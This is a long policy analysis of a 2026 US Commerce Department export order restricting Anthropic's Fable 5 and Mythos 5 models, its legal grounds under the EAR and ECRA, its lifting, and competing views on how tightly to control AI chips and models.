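Even a full set of test results would not settle the dispute, because the two sides may have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defense works only under the first, narrower standard, because withdrawing one model denies an adversary very little if other models offer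 the same help. The broader standard applies regardless of what other models can do.

Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because governments cannot take back an ability once it has spread. That standard is also easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call dangerous. The administration has not clearly chosen between the two standards. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, which sounds like the narrower standard. If the administration was applying that standard, the relevant comparison was between those models and Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed, which is the comparison Anthropic published.

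### The partial release and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

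Lutnick eased the order in a letter on June 26. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations named in an annex to the letter, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

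| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person | License needed for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff; still needed for other foreign persons | No change |
| June 30 | No license | No license |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which had more. This distinction makes little sense for employees, though it does for outside users, because officials had approved the organizations that received Mythos 5, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

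Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for others to report them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
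- to report malicious activity to the government

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a safeguard against the reported bypass, but the safeguard also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

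Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. As Spencer Fane observes, he set no criteria for deciding whether either had happened and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The government has not published the full terms of the commitments, so Anthropic's customers cannot judge how likely another shutdown is.

### Access to later models

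OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had its new model GPT-5.6 ready in the same month. The White House asked the company to delay a broad release, and on June 26 OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step toward wider availability, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

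No export order to OpenAI became public. OpenAI complied with a request two weeks after Anthropic, its main competitor, had lost two products for ignoring one or seeming to ignore it. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, was uneasy about the direction of policy. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he recalls Trump's promise to win the AI race by favoring innovation and warns that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

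By July the government was reportedly choosing the early users itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC's sources, that Anthropic needed approval for its list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI for the list in its own program, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) adds that a new government program called Gold Eagle would make those decisions centrally. The White House described participation as voluntary.

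Kessler's testimony that month casts doubt on whether the executive order's process is really "voluntary". Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who stay outside the process know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. A company can decline to take part, but it would then release its model under the threat of a letter like the one Anthropic received.

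On August 4 the White House presented a finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to let the government review their most capable models before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the administration had decided not to publish the document. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or who the trusted partners are, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026). Smaller developers have the most reason to complain, because they were not at the meeting and cannot tell whether the framework will cover their next model.

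### The two provisions behind the letter

A lawful license requirement needs a legal ground, an item covered by the EAR and an event that counts as an export. Lawyers have questioned the June 12 letter on all three.

One of the two grounds Lutnick cited was 15 CFR 744.22, a section of the EAR on military intelligence. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about that risk. But the section covers only a short list of countries, and the letter applied the same restrictions worldwide, including to civilians in countries such as Canada.

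The best defense of that breadth is that Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, and a Chinese agent could open an account from a third country. If the company could not keep such people out, perhaps only a worldwide requirement would. That argument would support an order to check users more carefully, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic needed a license for its own employees in San Francisco, whose citizenship it already knew.

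The other ground was 50 USC 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The statute provides for controls on technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. The 2018 notice was a step in that process, but BIS never completed it for general-purpose AI models. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it.

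Commerce could reply that interim controls exist because identifying a technology takes time, but this reading would let the department control almost anything by calling it emerging. Kessler's testimony also weakens the department's case, because he confirmed that no interagency review preceded the letter. He argued that is-informed letters do not require the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on license applications. That may be correct for letters in general, but section 4817 has its own procedure, which his argument does not address.

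### Whether a model is "technology"

A blueprint for a missile part easily counts as technology under the EAR, because a manufacturer needs it to make that part. Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. The word "models" has been in the regulatory definition since at least 1996 and refers to engineering models.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Each raises different legal problems.

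Model weights are the easiest case for export controls, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers them the actual item of technology. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers and customers never receive them, so a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would have applied mainly to foreign employees who work with the files, including some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

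To stop customers from using the models, Commerce had to treat use itself as an export.

### Whether using a model releases anything

Suppose a foreign lawyer in New York asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and she receives only the summary, not the model's weights, design or source code. Under the law, this is a deemed export only if Anthropic has released technology or source code to her.

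*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that access is not an export. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal it, and "theoretical or potential access" does not either. For example, a passenger on an aircraft can see the engine without learning how to build one. BIS took the same approach in its old opinions on software that customers use over a network.

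Supporters of this view also cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that Congress would not need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and only one chamber had passed this one. The published opinions are stronger evidence, because companies have relied on them for over a decade and BIS still had them on its website when it sent the letter.

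The government's most natural reply is that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing it. On this argument, giving a competitor access to the model amounts to giving it the technology.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of software that a machine runs. Skilled engineers can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of such reverse engineering does not make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

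The comparison has limits. The exclusion covers only releases to foreign persons inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export of software, but a user of Fable 5 abroad receives no object code. Distillation may also be much more practical than reverse engineering a large program. That is a good reason to worry about distillation, but it would justify limiting bulk queries rather than banning a lawyer from asking a single question. The order also left Anthropic's older models available to everyone, though competitors can distill those too.

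**Controlled answers.** A better argument for the government is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. If a model gave someone in China detailed instructions for making a controlled machine part, the text could be "information necessary" to produce the part, and Anthropic would have sent it abroad. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, because the user receives the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such outputs.

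This theory fits the law better than the others, but it covers much less than the letter did. It applies only to particular answers, and whether one needs a license would depend on the subject and the user's country. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with any controlled item, and the EAR do not cover information that is already public. Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models as a whole and named no controlled items. To justify a worldwide ban because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which is also the issue in the political dispute.

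**Publication.** Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption in the EAR for software that is widely available to the public. The exemption does not obviously apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic had published a way to use the model, not the model itself. But if Commerce insists that every user receives the model, then Anthropic had released it to a very large public, which looks a lot like publication. This argument would not help with Mythos 5, which had only a short list of users.

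Under the rules as they stood in June 2026, the argument that ordinary use of a model is not an export seems stronger than the argument that it is. It rests on the text of the regulations and on BIS's statements. The counterarguments require either a new meaning of "release" or facts about particular model answers, and the letter did not supply those facts. Not every lawyer found the order baseless. Rozenshtein called the general framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter.

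The government has other options. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already cover some cloud services to Russia, but the act has its own restrictions and no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the abilities that concern it and publish a control in the 0Y521 holding category, where it put the satellite-image software in 2020. Every developer would then know the threshold. BIS would still have to specify what counts as exporting a model that stays on its owner's servers.

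Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that new definitions will be enough. Export law controls the movement of things, but companies increasingly offer AI as a service that stays in one place. Officials who want to control its use must rely on the provider to watch its customers and judge their intentions. Private companies then decide who gets access, and they have commercial reasons to allow it.

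### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before someone speaks. Whether it limits export controls on AI depends partly on what counts as speech.

Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to publish encryption software abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the requirement, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognized that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

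First Amendment protection is harder to claim for model weights than for source code. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read as well as for machines to run, but weights aren't written by hand, and no one can learn a developer's opinion by reading billions of numbers. A developer could argue that choosing the training data and shaping the model's responses are expressive acts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved but argues that a licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections.

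Users have a more familiar claim, because the First Amendment protects a person's right to receive information as well as to speak, and Fable 5's answers consist mostly of language. The June order led to millions of Americans losing access to a source of information. The government would reply that the order restricted only foreign persons and that Anthropic chose to switch off everyone. But officials knew, or could have learned by asking, that the company could not separate foreign persons from other users. Foreign persons living in the United States also have free-speech rights, though foreigners abroad generally do not.

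If a court did treat access as protected, the procedure could matter as much as the reason for the restriction. Courts expect a system that licenses speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. The June letter gave no standard for granting a license. ECRA also exempts government actions under it from the statute normally used to challenge agencies in court, so a company must argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

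A separate argument relies on the Berman Amendment, a statute that prevents the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers. Lutnick relied on ECRA, which contains no such limit, so the argument helps only if a court decides that the order really rested on IEEPA or that the same principle should guide its reading of the EAR.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

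Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, built its software for drafting legal documents and managing cases on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., in a case to which Anthropic was not a party. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

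According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, and also raised the point about informational materials. The suit could have produced the first court ruling on whether using an AI model is an export.

Commerce lifted the order a week later. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Access had been restored, so there was nothing left for an injunction to stop. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate in time, but Legion did not test that exception. The dismissal sets no precedent, so the next company to receive such a letter will have to argue the question from the beginning.

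## Three views of how much to restrict

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 reflect a disagreement about what export controls can achieve. Some people want to deny China advanced chips and anything that can substitute for them. Others want American companies to sell as widely as security permits, because they think a country leads in a technology when the rest of the world uses its products. A third group would control only what buyers cannot get elsewhere and would make officials announce their criteria in advance.

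Few people take the same side on every question. The Trump administration opened the way for H200 sales to China and ten months later restricted Chinese companies' use of the same chips in foreign data centers. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls but objected to the order against its own models.

### Restrict tightly

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written the most developed case for tight controls, and members of Congress have added to it. Together their arguments rest on four premises:

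1. A country's supply of computing power limits how capable its AI can be.
2. For the next several years, China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself.
3. AI may become the main source of military power within those years, and whoever leads may then pull further ahead.
4. Chips are scarce, so American buyers go without the ones that China gets.

The first premise relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Developers can get more out of each chip, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 with a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost. But American developers can copy a published technique and apply it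 to more chips, so better methods alone do not close the gap.

Amodei responded to DeepSeek's success with an essay that month. He expected that AI smarter than nearly all humans at nearly everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. One answer there is that China would still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. If that is right, chip controls limit how much a country can use AI as well as what it can build.

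The second premise holds only for a limited time. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he thinks the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. If he is right about both, controls will delay China when a delay is most useful. If Chinese factories catch up before that period, American companies will have given up sales for a much smaller benefit.

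Amodei describes the AI he has in mind as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a system that can do the work of millions of experts at once. In his June 10, 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million of them, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drone manufacture. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

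He also expects each generation of AI to help design and train the next. A developer with a small lead would then do research faster and extend its lead. Much of the case for tight controls depends on this feedback. Without it, a six-month lead would not grow, and a rival could catch up whenever the leader slowed down.

Amodei concedes that chip controls alone cannot secure a long lead. In a position statement that Anthropic (2026) published on July 27, he argues that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, but he accepts that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. That lead would be far shorter than the three years in his comparison. He therefore wants the government to act against large-scale distillation as well as smuggling, and his argument depends on both measures unless even a few months'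 lead would be decisive.

Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI because he doubts that parity would last. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his January 2025 argument that China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI and combine them with its large industrial base. He also fears what an authoritarian government could do at home with AI, even if no country could defeat another. Police states have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and AI could do that work without refusing.

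A more mundane argument for a ban is that sales to China leave American buyers without chips, because production time used for a customer in Shanghai cannot be used for one in Texas. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI bill in 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling high-end chips to China while American customers are waiting. The government partly accepted this reasoning in January 2026, when it made the limit on H200 shipments to China depend on American supply. However, the argument would apply equally to chips bound for France, and it weakens as the shortage eases. Once supply catches up with demand, supporters of a ban have to rely on their other premises.

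They can also argue that some abilities of advanced AI resemble weapons, which is a reason to control it even if nobody is racing. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this argument in November 2026 when it restricted rented computing. In the rule's preamble, the bureau warns that foreign companies could use large amounts of American computing power to train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons. It also lists cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones, since a Chinese company already needed a license to buy the chips.

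These dangers are narrower than the one that worries Amodei. If the aim is to prevent particular military uses, officials can sensibly approve a Chinese retailer's application and refuse a weapons laboratory's. The November rule provides for this kind of case-by-case review. But if the aim is to keep China behind in AI generally, selling to the retailer is also a problem, because its chips add to the country's total and could later be used for something else.

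Tight controls have support in both parties. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about reports that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening statements. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met anyone in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

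Their agreement may not extend to every sale, since someone can oppose smuggling and military use and still support licensing an older chip for a Chinese hospital. Some Republicans went further when questioning Huang. Katie Britt called it "totally unacceptable" for his products to reach adversaries, whatever qualifications he attached. House Republican committee chairmen Brian Mast and John Moolenaar called for export control legislation before the end of the year, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial and that the American lead "has to be sustained".

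Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves while denying them to adversaries, and to admit more countries as they meet the group's standards. He supports the MATCH bill, and also the OVERWATCH bill, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China. Under this approach, American companies would lose their Chinese customers but few others. Countries such as Malaysia and the Gulf states are the hard cases, because they buy many chips but would not obviously qualify for a group of democracies.

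Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain if they have fewer chips. In the July statement, Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition, and he opposes a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Such a ban would protect Anthropic's sales more directly than chip controls do, so his opposition to it is some evidence that his denial is sincere.

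### Sell widely

Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Huang is the best-known advocate of selling more of them abroad. His first principle, in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". His second is that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He also defends open models, which he thinks help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

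The case for wide sales rests on three arguments. The first is that sales fund research. Designing a new chip costs about the same whether the company sells a million or ten million, so each additional customer helps pay for the next design. The second is that customers tend to stay with the chips they already use. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips usually rely on CUDA, its software platform, and would have to rewrite and retest their work to switch to another maker's chips. The third is that when an American company may not serve a customer, a rival gets the order and gains money and experience from filling it.

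In the Senate, Huang argued that more sales around the world would bring in more tax revenue, "which will fund more military". IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026) reports that Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, asked in reply whether the United States should also sell China its nuclear missiles and newest fighter jets. His question is a fair answer to the tax argument, which would justify selling anything. It does not answer the argument about research, because a missile maker does not need Chinese orders to pay for its next missile, but a chip company competing in a world market might need them to pay for its next chip.

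Huang worries most about competition from Huawei. In remarks prepared for House members on December 1, 2026, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow and spread its technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes his comparison with mobile networks: "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G".

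The comparison only partly supports his argument. Huawei did become a leading global supplier of 5G equipment, and Western governments later found its equipment expensive to remove. But by then the United States had no large maker of such equipment, and export controls were not the reason. The episode is good evidence that it matters who supplies the world's infrastructure, but much weaker evidence about whether selling to a rival's home market keeps the rival small.

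Huang's argument depends partly on the Chinese government, which can protect its domestic market by telling companies to buy Chinese. If it would do that anyway, American permission to sell changes little. The argument works best if Chinese companies would choose Nvidia and their government would let them.

Loyalty to a platform may matter more in AI than in most industries, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use. Users in other countries then have a reason to buy the chips those models were designed for. On this reasoning, if Chinese developers start designing for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, Nvidia can lose sales in other countries as well as in China.

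Huang told the senators that new generations of chips should go to American companies first and that American companies should then be free to sell "the older generations" worldwide. Senator Banks pointed out that this resembled his own GAIN AI bill, which Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill. It is unclear which chips he considers old. In his House interview two days earlier, he said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman is one of his critics. That is consistent with what he told the senators if Blackwell becomes an older generation once American customers have its successor.

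A limit that moves with each chip generation keeps the American lead steady, while a fixed limit lets it grow. Suppose each new generation has three times the computing power of the last. If China may always buy the previous generation, its best imported chip will always have a third of the power of the best American one. If the limit is instead fixed at the power of today's best American chip, the best American chip will be three times as powerful as China's best import after one new generation and nine times after two. The government's January 2026 terms for China use fixed numbers, which is why they exclude Blackwell. People who want the American lead to grow prefer a fixed limit, while people who want to keep Chinese customers prefer one that moves, because customers tend to leave a supplier whose products fall further behind each year.

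Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, suggested that the Pentagon could decide when chips are old enough to sell abroad. Huang said he would comply with whatever the government chose and, when pressed for his own opinion, said there were "always trade-offs", IANS reports.

The administration has adopted parts of this view. BIS gave reasons close to Huang's when it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-center equipment, models and applications, and the government can help with financing. A country that buys the whole package has more to replace if it later switches to a Chinese supplier.

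The packages must still comply with export controls, so the program mainly concerns countries other than China. Huang and Amodei hold similar views on selling to allies. They disagree mainly about China and about how to treat countries from which chips might reach it.

Amodei scorns the idea that the United States wins by spreading its technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang answers such comparisons by saying that the chips he would sell are far inferior to those in the United States. Both men rely on the fact that a chip can do almost anything. Huang sees it as an ordinary commercial product that mostly serves ordinary purposes, while Amodei argues that if it can help build any kind of intelligence, it can help build dangerous kinds too.

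David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the June order against Anthropic, has applied the case for wide distribution to models. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute". He expects that an agency that tested models before release would create long queues, like those at the state offices that issue American driving licenses. He also expects it would handicap the United States, because China would not impose the same constraints.

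Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in selling chips to China. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang complained to investors in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He may still be right about Huawei, which he has had more reason to study than most senators have, but his interest gives him a reason to care more about next year's sales than about military risks that other people would bear.

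### Restrict little, and by published rules

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks both camps are mistaken. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that those who favor strict controls assume American technology will always be the best, so they overlook what happens when controls encourage foreigners to develop alternatives. He cites night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier examples. Those who would sell everywhere, he writes, overlook that some of what American companies export in large quantities will reach China and Russia through careless checks or outright crime.

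Reinsch thinks leakage mattered less when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it, but matters a great deal now. He also accepts the argument about revenue, and describes China as both the best customer of American technology companies and their biggest threat. He offers no formula for how much to restrict, but compares the choice to winning a marathon by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and says he has always preferred running faster.

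The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. But a model used over the internet has no serial number to check, users can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American can pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

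This is an argument against controlling the use of models, but not against controlling chips. It also slightly overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic's servers are a kind of chokepoint. In June, however, the company could use them only to shut out everyone. Such a control may suit an emergency, but it is a poor way to keep technology from a particular country.

Alvin Graylin, who studies technology at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former senior intelligence official, go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). They accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help an enemy if its safeguards failed. But they consider the chip controls a warning, because they believe that denying China chips pushed it to build a cheaper system of its own and give it away. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on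 AI chips* (2025), published the week DeepSeek's model became famous, similarly argued that very broad controls can reduce American sales while encouraging Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also reject the comparison with nuclear materials. Keeping enriched uranium in a vault doesn't disrupt anyone's business, but customers build commercial AI models into their work. If the government can withdraw a model overnight, foreign companies and governments learn that depending on American AI is risky. No American export list covers the parts of the AI economy in which China leads, such as refining rare earths, making batteries and expanding its electricity supply.

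They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home, with testing before release. They dismiss Sacks's fear that this would handicap American companies, because China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public. Their proposal is attractive because a model too dangerous for a Canadian programmer is probably too dangerous for an American teenager, and a rule about the model protects people from misuse by either. But a model can be safe enough for the public and still useful to a foreign army, and domestic testing would do little to keep that army from using it.

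These critics agree more about procedure than about how much government they want. The R Street Institute objects that officials acted against Anthropic on a third party's claim, without published criteria or notice, and did nothing about a competing OpenAI model that was reportedly vulnerable to the same technique. It wants rules durable and predictable enough that other countries will build on American AI. It is also wary of bureaucracy and describes the June order as the mandatory preclearance the president had just promised not to impose.

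The AI policy publication Transformer has no such objection to preclearance. Its *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that dangerous models probably do need government oversight and that companies should not decide alone which risks society bears. It criticizes the administration for creating a licensing system without agreed thresholds or formal tests, and for stretching a law meant for exports instead of seeking new authority from Congress.

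Such a law would have to define what it controls. Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model, and each calls for a different rule. Weights can be treated much like other valuable technical files. A rule about answers could list dangerous subjects. A rule about access would have to specify the users, the models and how a provider should check. Congress would also have to decide how a company can challenge an order.

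The argument for restricting little is that a control protects the country only if the buyer cannot get something similar elsewhere. When substitutes exist, American sellers lose business to the companies that make them. When officials can act without stated criteria, even customers not subject to any order have a reason to leave. On this view, the government should control only products without close substitutes and publish the criteria it uses.

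Companies design around published limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and then the H20, while a private letter can stop a shipment before anyone has time to adapt. Passing a law also takes years, and Amodei points out that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. A statute could address both problems by letting officials act immediately for a short period, provided that they then explain themselves and face a review. The June order lasted 18 days, so the review would have to be quick to be useful.

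The test of availability elsewhere should also consider quality and quantity. A foreign product may be good enough for a bank but not for a weapons laboratory, or available in hundreds when a developer needs hundreds of thousands. Supporters of chip controls can accept the test and still argue that China has no comparable supply. Graylin and Rosenwasser would answer that it soon will, partly because of the controls.

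### Why Anthropic backs one control and opposed another

Anthropic supports denying chips to China and has itself suffered from an export control. Critics could call that inconsistent, but the company has two reasonable replies.

A company gives up more control when it sells chips than when it sells access to a model. After a chip reaches a Chinese data center, the buyer can use it for years to train whatever it likes. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A mistaken sale of chips is therefore harder to undo than a mistaken decision to give a customer access.

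The other concerns procedure. Two days before the June order, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block models over only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The law would also guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter to Anthropic came with no such safeguard. Anthropic therefore wants more regulation of models than Sacks does, and more legal protection than Commerce gave it.

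Amodei's position still contains some tension. If AI is as powerful as he expects, a rival gains something from using the best American model, even without the chips to build its own. He has written that people in China should share AI's benefits in science and medicine, but he also wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Both goals require providers to tell harmless users from dangerous ones, which proved so difficult in June.

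### Four disputed points

The disagreement is partly about values. Someone who most fears an authoritarian superpower will accept losses that someone worried about American jobs will not. But the three views also lead to different predictions, which evidence can support or weaken. The entries on foreign staff in the first two columns are inferences from each view's premises, because the debate between Huang and his critics has mostly been about chips.

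| Disputed point | Restrict tightly | Sell widely | Restrict little, by published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Chinese AI | China stays behind while it lacks chips, and selling more to it narrows the gap | Controls speed up Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, so any delay is temporary | Controls work only at real bottlenecks, and denial elsewhere encourages substitutes |
| Cost to American firms | Modest, because American and allied buyers take the chips | Large and growing, as lost revenue reduces research and rivals gain scale | Real, and due to uncertainty as well as lost sales |
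| Behavior of buyers abroad | Allies stay if they can buy freely, because American products are better | Buyers take what is available and then stay with it | Buyers look for alternatives once they see that access can vanish overnight |
| Foreign staff | Limits on the most sensitive work are worth some loss of talent | Losing foreign engineers weakens the products that America hopes to sell | Broad bans shut out people whom American laboratories need |

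Some facts are consistent with more than one view. If Chinese models improve quickly under controls, Huang can say that the controls provoked the effort, and Amodei can say that the models would have improved faster with more chips. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what Chinese developers would have done without the restrictions. Sales figures also need careful interpretation. Nvidia can lose nearly all its Chinese business and still grow if other customers buy every chip it makes. In that case, the loss may do little harm to its research until demand weakens.

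Buyers' purchases are also better evidence than their announcements, because a government that promises to become independent of American AI may keep buying it for years, and a company that has said nothing may be testing a Chinese model. For restrictions on foreign staff, it is useful to compare the secrets protected with the work that stops when an engineer loses access. The balance could differ greatly between a rule covering a few files and one covering every model a company makes.

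## Whether controls slow Chinese AI

### What would count as success

The controls could succeed by leaving China with fewer or worse chips, by weakening or delaying its AI models, or by limiting its military's use of AI. One of these can happen without the others. A developer short of chips may still train a good model by using them efficiently, and an army can run a finished model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

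Judging any of these effects requires knowing what China would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe. The lag between Chinese and American models does not measure the controls' effect. If Chinese models are four months behind, the controls may have caused none of that lag or all of it. They may even have caused more than four months of delay, if Chinese developers would otherwise be ahead. The controls also affect American models, because some of the chips China could not buy went to American companies.

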